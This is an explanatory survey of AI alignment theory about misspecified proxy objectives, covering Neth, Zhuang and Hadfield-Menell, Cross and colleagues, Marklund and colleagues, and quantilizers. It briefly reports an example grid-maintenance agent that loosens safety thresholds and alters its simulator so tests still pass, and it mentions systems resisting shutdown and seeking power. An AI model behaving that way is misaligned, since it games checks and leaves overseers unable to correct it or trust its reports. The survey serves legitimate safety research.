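
Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that are easier to interpret. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every best possible state has at least one feature the proxy doesn't mention above its minimum. Maximising the proxy reduces all such features to their minimum, so if Minimal Balance holds, it never leads to a best possible state.

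Neth supports this condition with an analogy to bargaining. If the features were people dividing a fixed amount of resources, a good agreement would not leave everyone absent from the negotiations with nothing. The condition also requires very little agreement about values, because people need only agree on which worlds are best and do not have to rank the others or put numbers on them.

However, a world that falls short of the best possible one could still be much better than today's. Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some feature that the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. A university department that judges its research by counting publications would meet this condition if no number of papers could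 make up for a total lack of significance.

Neth's example with x + y satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, because the best state contains beauty. It satisfies Actual Balance only from (3, 3), because from (2, 2) a world without beauty can still be an improvement.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The earlier result already shows that the feature will reach its minimum, and Actual Balance adds the claim that this would be worse than the present. It is useful because it turns a technical question about sets into one that people can consider for particular features, such as whether any possible world without beauty, or without friendship, or without experience, would be better than ours.

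The condition is also harder to meet when the optimiser can command far more resources than people have now. If the cost limit in the example rises from 20 to 20 million, maximising x from (3, 3) leads to about (24.25, 0). True utility then rises from 6 to about 24 if it is x + y, even though beauty has disappeared, but still falls from 9 to zero if it is x times y. An unlimited optimiser could use whole galaxies, so if the omitted thing adds to total value rather than multiplying it, the resulting world might easily be better than today's and still fall far short of what was possible.

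Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the utility of the best possible state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. In the original example with x + y, the ideal loss is about 2.4, while the actual loss is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, when starting from (2, 2). Minimal Balance guarantees that the ideal loss is above zero, and Actual Balance guarantees the same for the actual loss, but neither condition implies that the loss is large.

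### Whether features can come apart

In the model, increasing any feature uses resources, which leaves less for all the others. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer wrote that the paper relied heavily on such assumptions and that a casual reader might think the theorems showed more than they do. Another rejected the set-up because it implicitly assumed a general AI that could carry out arbitrary tasks, which no system could do at the time. The thought experiment of an unlimited optimiser makes the same assumption by design.

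Sam Marks raised a related objection in *Proxy misspecification and the capabilities vs. value learning race* (May 2022), after hearing Hadfield-Menell give a talk on the argument. Marks accepted the theorem but denied that a real system could vary each feature independently, because a system chooses actions, and one action usually affects many features at once. He argued that many of the things people value rise and fall together in the situations that are easy to bring about, so the more of them a proxy includes, the harder it is to raise those without also raising the rest.

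Marks concluded that at any given level of capability, a proxy is good enough if its error is small enough. The acceptable error shrinks as capability grows, because more capable systems find ways to separate features that used to go together. But more capable systems may also be better at learning what people value. Marks did not claim to know which effect would be stronger.

Neth's example can illustrate the shrinking margin. Suppose a weak system cannot push happiness more than 1 unit above beauty. If it maximises happiness within that limit, it reaches about (3.74, 2.74), with a total of 6.47, which is 97% of the best possible value. A stronger system that can create a gap of 3 units reaches about (4.15, 1.15), with a total of 5.30. People who started at (3, 3), a total of 6, would therefore gain if the weaker system maximised this proxy and lose if the stronger one did. *Consequentialist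 Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a similar formal result, that some imperfect proxy improves on the present as long as the system's capabilities are limited enough.

Marks's objection therefore does little to protect people from an optimiser with unlimited reach. Only connections that hold in every physically possible world would constrain it. If its goal mentions the happiness of living humans, for instance, it has to keep some humans alive. It wouldn't have to keep them healthy, because although health and happiness usually go together today, a sufficiently good drug could make a dying person happy.

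### Three remedies and their limits

As Kovarik and colleagues have observed, the problem is easy to fix within the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show, for example, that if the robot leaves every unmentioned feature unchanged, people can choose a proxy such that any increase in it also increases true utility. In Neth's example, a robot that starts at (3, 3) and must keep beauty at 3 can raise happiness to about 3.58, for a total of 6.58, almost the best possible.

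Outside the model, it is hard to protect a long list of features that nobody has written down, and keeping them constant may not be desirable. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that if the proxy left out the height of a growing tree, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree back.

Neth considers three broader remedies. The first is to avoid proxies altogether by building a system that obeys the axioms of decision theory, so that nobody has to write down a utility function. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A standard result shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if they were maximising some utility function. But the axioms ensure only that preferences are consistent, and a system that wanted to kill everyone could satisfy them. Requiring the system to learn human preferences as well would not help much if, as Neth believes,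 this is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove can lead to the best possible state. At each step, people give the robot a proxy containing only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot holds everything else constant. In the content example, revenue and engagement start at 3 and have the highest sensitivity, while diversity and well-being start at 6.4 and have the lowest. A proxy for revenue and diversity brings both to 5, and a second proxy does the same for engagement and well-being. The total rises from 18.8 to 19.4 and then to 20. Each proxy omits half of what the designers care about, but they replace it before it does harm.

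To choose these proxies, people would need to measure every feature and know how much each currently contributes to true utility. Neth asks why anyone who could do that would need a proxy. The proof also relies on compactness.

The robot also must not change the world too quickly for people to respond, or interfere when they replace its goal. If it is free to waste resources and nothing protects the features its goal leaves out, it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in that case, people can guarantee that they lose nothing only by switching the robot off immediately.

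Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", requires less knowledge, because people need only know whether things are getting better or worse. They construct the best proxy they can, let the system pursue it, stop it when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. In Neth's example, a robot that starts from (3, 3) and first spends the spare resources on happiness raises the total from 6 to 6.58 before it begins to sacrifice beauty. People who stopped it then would keep almost all the available value.

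People may find it hard to tell even whether a system is making life better or worse, because some effects are delayed and others involve features that nobody can measure. A natural disaster might also make life worse while the proxy was working well, leading people to stop the system for the wrong reason.

True utility does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that under some conditions it falls at first and later improves, so people who stopped at the first decline would miss the recovery. Under others it declines from the start, and stopping can only limit the damage.

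Neth adds that the system might resist being switched off, although he thinks this problem is probably easier to solve than building an ideal proxy for every situation. In the thought experiment nobody can stop the optimiser, so a rule for when to stop would have to be built in before it gained its power.

All of these results concern proxies that leave something out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the separate case of proxies that include every feature but weight some of them wrongly.

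## Objectives that leave nothing out but are slightly wrong

A goal can include everything people care about and still be wrong, for example by weighting all features equally when some matter more, as Neth noted. Cross and colleagues asked how accurate a goal must be for unlimited optimisation of it to be safe. In their model, researchers train a powerful agent that assigns a value to every possible state of the world. They can't make these values identical to human ones, but they can guarantee that the two sets pass a similarity test. They then deploy the agent, and its power grows without limit. The guarantee is generous because it covers all possible states, not just the ones the researchers have examined.

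### Optimisers and catastrophic proxies

Before the agent acts, each state of the world has some probability. An optimiser, in the formal sense, takes these starting probabilities, a goal and a level of power k, and returns new probabilities. It must meet four conditions:

1. With zero power, the probabilities stay the same.
2. As power grows, the expected score on the goal never falls.
3. As power grows without limit, the score becomes almost certain to exceed any level below the highest possible one.
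4. As power grows without limit, the expected score approaches the highest possible one.

Conditions 3 and 4 are equivalent if scores have an upper and a lower limit, as they do in all the theorems. Condition 3 excludes a case that can arise without such limits, in which an agent makes the world almost certainly worthless but still raises its expected score by giving tiny probabilities to more and more valuable states.

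One example is the Boltzmann optimiser. If p(x) is the starting probability of state x and g(x) is the agent's score for it, the new probability is

p(x)e<sup>kg(x)</sup> / Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y)e<sup>kg(y)</sup>

The top of the fraction gives more weight to states with higher scores, and the bottom makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two states start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 more than the other. At a power of 10, the higher-scoring state becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at a power of 100, about 22,000 times as likely. An optimiser that jumps straight to a single top-scoring state also meets the definition.

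A proxy is catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities, optimising it drives expected human value to its lowest possible level as power grows without limit. A partly catastrophic proxy need only lower human value to a stated level, η, or below. To ask whether a future would be worthless, one could set η at the value of an empty universe. A fully catastrophic proxy would produce something worse than an empty universe if any possible world is worse than that.

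Under this definition, a proxy is catastrophic only if it fails under every optimiser, which leaves out many dangerous goals. Suppose an agent gives its highest score to two states, one wonderful and one terrible. Some optimisers would choose the wonderful state, so the goal does not count as catastrophic, but nobody would want to deploy the agent.

### One wrong score

In the simplest setting, the world has a finite number of states. People value each one from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). The test limits the share of states that the agent and people value differently.

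If people consider no state perfect, any test that allows a proxy to differ from human values on even one state also allows a catastrophic proxy. One such proxy matches the human scores except that the worst state scores a perfect 1. All other states score less than 1, so every optimiser of this proxy ends up at the worst state.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight. A train that turns loses time, and the trains crash if both turn. The last column below shows the result of applying the Boltzmann formula to the agent's values, with all four states equally likely at the start.

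| State | Human value | Agent's value | Probability at a power of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 26% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 70% |

At a power of 100, the probability of a crash is 99.995%.

The agent disagrees with people about one state in four, which most testers would notice. But the number of states doubles with every extra switch. Ten switches have 1,024 states, so the researchers can rule out a catastrophic proxy only if the agent disagrees with people about none of them. Twenty switches have more than a million states, and testers who checked a thousand at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the one wrong score.

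The test can be less strict if people consider some states perfect. Any perfect state that kept its score of 1 would be among the agent's favourites, and some optimisers would choose it. A catastrophic proxy must therefore score every perfect state below 1, and must also get at least one other state wrong if people's values take at least three different levels. If 100 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, such a proxy would need at least 101 errors, so a test that allowed 9% disagreement would exclude it. That test would still pass an agent whose only error was to value the worst setting as highly as the perfect ones, and the outcome would then depend on how the agent broke ties.

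### A spike too thin to notice

The real world has far more than a few thousand states, and similar states usually have similar values. The second setting therefore represents the world as a point in a many-dimensional box, whose coordinates could stand for the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a limited space. Human and agent values both range from 0 to 1 and vary continuously across the box. The test draws states at random and requires that the two values rarely differ by more than a small tolerance.

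Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass this test however small the tolerance and however rare the permitted exceptions. Their proof starts with a copy of the human values and adds a thin spike at the worst state, raising the agent's value there to 1. It trims the rest of the copy slightly so that only the tip of the spike has a value of 1. It also adds a thin dip to 0 somewhere else, because every value function in the model must reach both 0 and 1. The spike and dip can be so narrow that the test almost never draws a state inside them.

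For example, suppose each state is a number between 0 and 1 and its human value is that same number, so the worst state is 0. A proxy passes the test if it makes errors larger than 0.01 in fewer than one state in a thousand. It could copy the human values, trimmed to lie between 0.005 and 0.995, but add a spike between 0 and 0.0003 and a dip 0.0006 wide in the middle. This proxy would pass because it would make errors larger than 0.01 in less than 0.09% of states.

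Suppose a Boltzmann optimiser pursues this proxy and all states are equally likely at the start. Expected human value is initially 0.5, rises to about 0.99 at a power of 1,000, and falls to about 0.02 at a power of 3,000. People watching the agent become more powerful would see things improve for a long time and then collapse. Partly for this reason, Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options.

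If testers knew which state was worst, they could check the proxy there, and a proxy that passed could not be fully catastrophic. But the proxy could still spike right next to the worst state, where human value is only slightly higher, so partly catastrophic proxies would still exist for every η above zero.

### The right features in the wrong proportions

The third setting is closest to Yudkowsky's picture of human value as a combination of many things. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people value a list of features and always prefer more of each. But here the agent also prefers more of every feature and can differ from people only in how it trades one against another.

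An agent like this takes any chance to get more of one feature without giving up any of another, so it always reaches the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no such chance remains. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible amounts of each feature have limits, any point on the frontier can be the unique favourite of some agent that values everything people value. The worst result such an agent can produce is therefore the point on the frontier that people like least.

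Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Better ingredients cost more, so the restaurant can serve many poor meals or fewer good ones. At one extreme, it serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction falls to zero. An agent that prefers more satisfaction to less can still prefer this outcome if it values extra meals highly enough. Its owners may have expected a compromise because they trained it to care about both.

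How wrong the proportions must be before much value is lost depends on the shape of the frontier. In Neth's example, the features are happiness (x) and beauty (y), and 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> can be at most 20. Suppose the proxy adds the two features but gives happiness too much weight. The last two columns show how much of the best possible value remains if people's true utility is the sum of the features or their product.

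| Weight on happiness (beauty has 1) | Final happiness and beauty | Value kept, if true utility is x + y | Value kept, if true utility is x × y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 and 3.32 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3.74 and 2.74 | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 4.06 and 1.74 | 87% | 64% |
| 20 | 4.25 and 0 | 64% | 0% |

Doubling the weight on happiness does little harm in either case. The proxy eliminates beauty altogether only if it overweights happiness by a factor of about nineteen, because each extra unit of happiness uses more resources than the last.

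If costs do not rise in this way, small mistakes can matter much more. Suppose that x and y can add up to at most 5, and people value x times y. The best state has 2.5 of each. An optimiser given the proxy 1.01x + y would put everything into x, because x always scores slightly more for the same resources, and human value would fall to zero. The proxy includes both features with almost equal weights, but it adds them instead of multiplying them.

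In many situations, an agent that values all the right features cannot reach the worst state. In Neth's example, that state is a world with no happiness or beauty, and the agent would never choose it because it could easily have more of both. Cross and colleagues show that full catastrophe requires a possible state that, compared with any other state, is better on at least one feature and worse on at least one. They consider this possible but not very natural, and say the same of worlds whose shape protects people from any partial catastrophe.

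### When a small error is harmless

The spike and the restaurant's priorities both involve large errors in at least some states. If the error is small in every state, unlimited optimisation can do only limited damage.

Suppose the proxy g differs from true utility f by at most e in every possible state. Let x be the state people like best and y the state the proxy ranks highest. Then:

- f(y) ≥ g(y) − e, because the proxy overrates y by at most e.
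- g(y) ≥ g(x), because the proxy ranks y highest.
- g(x) ≥ f(x) − e, because the proxy underrates x by at most e.

Together these give f(y) ≥ f(x) − 2e, so people lose at most 2e by getting the world that scores highest on the proxy instead of the one they value most. More power cannot increase this loss, since y already has the highest proxy score.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves a version of this result for agents that act repeatedly and care less about later rewards than earlier ones. It also shows that the limit cannot be improved. If one action is worth 1 and another is worth 1 − 2e, an agent that scores both at 1 − e may choose the worse one every time.

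In their model, an agent with a slightly wrong goal can also rewrite itself without making the problem worse if it optimises perfectly, because it accepts only changes that serve its almost correct goal. An agent that has the right goal but sometimes makes slightly suboptimal choices is less reliable, because it may accept a change whose harm is so far in the future that it hardly counts now. If each step's rewards count 1% less than those of the step before, a loss of about 150 units at step 500 counts as only one unit at the start.

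Value is not fragile if "slightly wrong" means that a proxy's error is small in every state, because the 2e limit then caps the loss at twice the largest error. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and the best possible world a value of 1. Optimising a proxy that was never wrong by more than 0.25 would lead to a world with at least half of the best possible value. The spike proxy is nearly perfect in almost every state, but its error at the worst state is 1, so the limit does not rule out that state.

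The proof also assumes more than it needs. The agent could badly underrate most good worlds without harm, as long as it recognised one excellent world and never greatly overrated a bad one. The second condition is still strict, because it covers every bad world the agent could bring about.

Winter Cross, who proved the main theorems about catastrophic proxies, doubts that any training method could provide such a guarantee. The largest error depends on the whole set of states, and changing the agent's values in one tiny region can alter it completely. Testing would miss such an error unless it happened to cover that region. If researchers knew that neither the agent's values nor human values could change quickly from one state to the next, they could test a grid of states and assume that the states in between were safe. But even for a world of only 100 atoms, with ten possible values for each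 of an atom's three coordinates, the grid would have 10<sup>300</sup> points.

### Whether training would produce such a goal

The theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the spike proxy is not particularly natural. They expect that under a strict test, the most natural proxies would serve people well.

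However, an error can be unlikely in any particular state but likely to exist somewhere. Suppose each of the million or so settings of 20 switches had an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly getting the top score. The chance of at least one such error would be about 65%, and an unlimited optimiser would find any that existed. Errors in a trained system are unlikely to be independent, so this is not an estimate of the real risk, but it shows why a low error rate is not enough.

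Calculating the risk requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. A natural suggestion is a simplicity prior, which gives a function higher probability if a shorter program can produce it. A spike takes extra code to describe, so a catastrophic proxy might seem very unlikely.

The difficulty with a simplicity prior is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a long row of zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. But someone could design a language in which the second program is shorter, and a simplicity prior based on that language might predict that the next digit is a one.

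The same trick can make a catastrophic proxy as probable as anyone likes. In any binary programming language, someone could add ten zeros to the start of every program, then add a rule that the computer outputs the catastrophic proxy if any of the first ten digits is a one. The new language can still express everything the old one could, with programs only ten digits longer, but a random string of digits now produces the catastrophic proxy at least 99.9% of the time. Using a harmless proxy in the same rule would make catastrophe very improbable.

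Defenders of simplicity priors reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because all such priors eventually make the same predictions. Neth argues that this is not true of every approximation a computer could run. Even where it is true, the predictions converge only for more data of the same kind, and an unlimited optimiser may create a world unlike anything in its data. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a simplicity prior to choose actions. They found that an unlucky choice of language can make it misbehave drastically.

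Real neural networks do not use an arbitrary language, so researchers can measure which functions they favour. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that give a yes-or-no answer to seven yes-or-no inputs. They set the networks' parameters at random 100 million times and found that individual simple functions appeared much more often than individual complex ones. The strength of this preference depended on how widely they spread the parameters. With a wide spread, the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that the networks usually produced a complex one.

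They then trained networks on half of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with the weaker preference made many more mistakes when the correct function was simple. This supports the expectation that a well-designed network would rarely learn an isolated spike. But the test measured the share of wrong answers, which can be very small even for a catastrophic proxy in a large world.

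A preference for simplicity can also cause errors. In the networks with the stronger preference, the function that training produced most often was usually simpler than the correct one. If a system learned human values in the same way, it might use equal weights where people's weights differ, or add features together where people multiply them. These mistakes are more like the restaurant agent's than the spike, and how much value they would destroy depends on which trade-offs are possible.

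## How much a safe objective must say, and what weaker optimisation allows

People can usually correct an error in a goal once they discover it. Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that such corrections do not make the goal safe, because a capable agent could exploit far more errors than anyone could list in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a goal must contain a minimum amount of information about human preferences for such an agent to pursue it without causing a catastrophe.

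One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It scores well when there are few outages and the software passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Both changes raise its score and make a huge blackout more likely.

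### Random actions and random goals

In the model, every outcome has a true value between −1 and 1. The designers first give the agent a goal, which scores outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. The agent then learns how the world works and picks the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected score.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. Suppose an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot. Its policy reflects no knowledge of the world or of what people want, so the robot will probably fall over and lie there. They define the contemporary value as the best average result that such an uninformed policy can achieve, which is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI.

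Suppose the robot is superintelligent and understands the world perfectly, but its goal is a random function of the images from its camera. It would rearrange everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. The primordial value is the best average result from optimising an uninformed goal. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero, because they think most possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people.

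The first robot is useless but does little harm, since causing great harm takes skill. A catastrophe, in their sense, is an average result below a chosen threshold between the two values. The definition covers futures of very different quality. If today's world has a value of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.59, a slightly worse world counts as a catastrophe. An agent that set out to minimise human value could bring about a future much worse than the primordial value.

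### The minimum amount of information

The first theorem measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The goal must contain at least

(1/a) × [t log<sub>2</sub>(t/b) + (1 − t) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about people's true preferences. Here t is the threshold. The baseline, b, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation, a measure of how much the value of the result varies when the agent optimises an uninformed goal. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the worlds the agent might turn out to be in, and a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

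The part in square brackets is the information needed to raise the average result from b to t in a single situation. Dividing by a accounts for the number of situations the goal has to cover. For example, suppose a shopper sends a friend to a market with a million stalls, only one of which will be open. The shopper likes one item in a hundred at each stall, so a friend with no instructions would choose well 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes about 2.3 bits of instructions for the open stall. But the shopper has to write the instructions before anyone knows which stall will be open, so the instructions must cover every stall, which takes about 2.3 million bits.

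The theorem's minimum of 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, or less text than a typical novel contains. If people supplied the information only by choosing the better of two outcomes, they would need to make at least 2.3 million choices, because each choice would provide at most one bit. A large company could collect that many. However, the theorem does not show that a goal with 2.3 million bits would be safe, because it gives only a minimum.

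Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future history of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, which they consider feasible. But any particular history will probably be unattainable, so the goal would need to cover millions or billions of alternatives. If singling out one safe outcome takes a terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the other inputs stay the same, the minimum is about 500,000 terabytes. Every person alive would have to make about 500 million comparisons to supply that much information.

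The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the inputs:

| Threshold | Baseline | Highest attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | One in a million | 210,000 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | One in a million | 4.5 million bits |
| 0.5 | 2<sup>−8 trillion</sup> | One in a million | 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |
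| 0.5 | 2<sup>−8 trillion</sup> | 1 | 4 trillion bits |

The figure in the fourth row requires a baseline with about 2.4 trillion zeros after the decimal point. The length of a history does not by itself produce such a number. If one history in a hundred were safe, 6.6 bits would be enough to single out a safe one, whatever their length. Safe histories could still be extremely rare, because most possible sequences of data are noise, like the static on an untuned television.

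But the baseline also includes half the standard deviation, so people would have to assign almost exactly the same value to the worlds that random goals produce. If these worlds had an average value of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001, the baseline would be 0.0005 and the minimum would be 4.5 million bits.

Keeping the average above 0.1 takes less than a tenth of the information needed to keep it above 0.5. By this measure, avoiding a nearly worthless future is much easier than securing a good one.

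In the thought experiment, the multiplier of a million comes from uncertainty about what the optimiser can achieve, so it gets smaller when the optimiser can achieve more. If the optimiser could bring about any outcome in any world it might find itself in, every outcome would have an attainability of 1, and people would need to single out only one safe outcome. A real calculation would probably use a lower attainability, because designers would not know exactly which detailed histories physics allowed.

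### What one outcome reveals about another

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that people dislike one outcome doesn't help predict how they would feel about any other. In the market, the shopper's taste at one stall would not help predict their taste at the next. But if the shopper simply liked green things, one short instruction would work at every stall. Human preferences have a lot of this kind of structure. Someone who sees no value in a history full of static will see none in a slightly different history full of static, so a single rule could exclude both.

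Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it with a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups and assume that people value everything within a group equally, while the values of different groups are independent. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The formula is the same, except that it uses the attainability of groups instead of single outcomes.

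They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. If a single outcome then has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, so does the whole group, and the multiplier remains a million.

The multiplier is much smaller if the members of a group are attainable in different circumstances. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, so the multiplier falls from a million to 1.6. Large groups such as "histories in which people live well" might be more like this, since a powerful agent that could not bring about one such history could probably bring about another. An agent can also nearly always do nothing. If people valued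 all the histories in which it did nothing about equally, that group alone would have an attainability close to 1 and would remove the multiplier.

The model also assumes that the designers' message carries information about preferences but adds none about the world. A shopper who knew which stall would be open would need only 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the goal while the agent is learning. People could correct the agent as they watched it, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn more about people's wishes from its surroundings. The researchers leave open whether this would prevent catastrophe.

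Large language models, which learn to predict text, already receive a great deal of information about what people love, fear and regret, and about how the world works. Developers train them on trillions of words, and ten trillion words take up about 60 terabytes. Even if only one part in 200 million of that text concerned preferences, it would supply 2.3 million bits about them. The full 60 terabytes is far less than 500,000 terabytes, but the larger figure depends on ruling out most of the generalisation that such text makes possible.

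The theorem concerns the information in the goal, so having that information elsewhere in the system isn't enough. Training text can meet the requirement only if it shapes the system's goal as well as its knowledge.

### How a poor goal can still help

Marklund and colleagues call their result about weaker agents Goldilocks' Law. Under this law, however small the limit on a goal's information, some goal within that limit will lead to a better average outcome than the contemporary value if the agent optimises it weakly enough. The only other condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out to be better than others.

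The agent in this theorem starts with an equal chance of choosing any of the best uninformed policies. It then changes those chances to increase its expected score, with a penalty for moving them away from their starting values. The resulting probabilities follow the same formula as the Boltzmann optimiser, applied to policies instead of states. A stronger optimiser gives the score more weight relative to the penalty.

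The proof uses a goal made of a little true utility and a lot of random noise. When optimisation is weak, the noise is as likely to favour bad policies as good ones, so its effects cancel on average. The small amount of true utility then shifts the choice towards better policies. The initial improvement is larger when the policies differ more in their true value.

The theorem doesn't specify how strong the optimisation should be or how large the improvement would be at its peak. With almost no information, the improvement could be tiny. Developers already limit optimisation in rough ways, by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour during later training and by stopping training early.

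### Finding the breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. Even a perfectly written objective would not produce a system that perfectly satisfied it, because a network of limited size cannot represent every function, its training data cover only some of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best settings. These errors add to any errors in the objective.

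The effect of strong optimisation depends on how often extreme values occur in true utility and in the error, which is the proxy score minus true utility. Mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka suggest that optimisation remains useful if extreme values of true utility are more common than extreme errors, but can become useless or harmful if extreme errors are more common.

Suppose the true utility of possible plans follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right for all but one plan in 10,000, and it adds a random error between 0 and 10,000 to that plan's score. The best-scoring 1% of plans have an average true utility of about 2.6, because most of them really are good. The best-scoring 0.01% consist almost entirely of plans with large errors, and their average true utility is about zero. If those plans also tended to be harmful,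 the average would fall below zero.

This example specifies the errors, so people can locate the turning point. With human values, nobody can write down the true utility, so nobody can measure how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that developers need to set a principled limit on optimisation beforehand, either by stopping training with a margin of safety or by restricting model size, but it does not calculate that limit.

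It also calls harmful over-optimisation a plausible default, because the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. This part of the argument is less secure, because the mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and if nobody can measure the tails, nobody can confirm that extreme errors are the more common ones. Uncertainty about when optimisation becomes harmful is a good reason to limit it, but is not evidence that a system is close to that point.

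The paper finally argues that a system past the breaking point would resist correction, because keeping its power would help with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that capable agents seek power, but concluded that it may not predict much, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked.

### Choosing at random from the best options

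Quantilizers, which Cross and colleagues favoured, limit the damage from a bad goal without anyone having to find out how much optimisation the goal can take before it fails. In Jessica Taylor's original proposal, the designers start with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and weight each by how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by its goal and chooses at random from a fixed top fraction, such as the best 1%. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, compares the result to a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

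Suppose a person chooses among a million equally likely ordinary actions, one of which would be disastrous. Their chance of disaster is one in a million. The quantilizer chooses from the best-scoring 1%, which contains 10,000 actions. If the disastrous action is among them, the quantilizer has a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing it; otherwise the chance is zero. If the disastrous action had the highest score, a maximiser would choose it every time.

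More generally, a quantilizer that selects from the top fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour, so it can multiply the expected harm by at most 1/q. This holds however bad the goal is. The spike proxy, for instance, wrongly favoured a region that made up 0.03% of all states. If ordinary behaviour made every state equally likely, a quantilizer that selected from the top 1% would land in that region at most 3% of the time, and expected human value would stay above 0.96.

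*Explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating a quantilizer without listing all possible actions, by drawing samples from a source of safe behaviour, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. A system could draw 100 samples and use the one with the highest score. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, the chance that any of the 100 is disastrous is at most one in 10,000, and the chance that the system uses a disastrous one can't be higher than that.

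Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restated Taylor's guarantee in terms of hidden costs that the goal leaves out. If hidden costs average k across ordinary actions, the quantilizer's average true utility is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. In the table below, k is 0.01 and the proxy scores of ordinary actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

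| Selects from | Average proxy score | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary actions | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| The top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| The top 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| The top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Each step down from 10% adds less than 1 to the score but multiplies the possible hidden harm by ten. Taylor proved that no other way of choosing actions can guarantee a higher true utility than a quantilizer can, if all we know about the hidden harm is its average among ordinary actions.

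The guarantee holds only if the goal leaves out no large benefits, though it may leave out costs. Otherwise, ordinary actions might include one with a large hidden benefit and another with a large hidden cost, which offset each other so that the average looks harmless. A quantilizer could then favour the harmful action, with no limit on the damage. Carey showed that in this situation only simply imitating ordinary behaviour comes with a guarantee.

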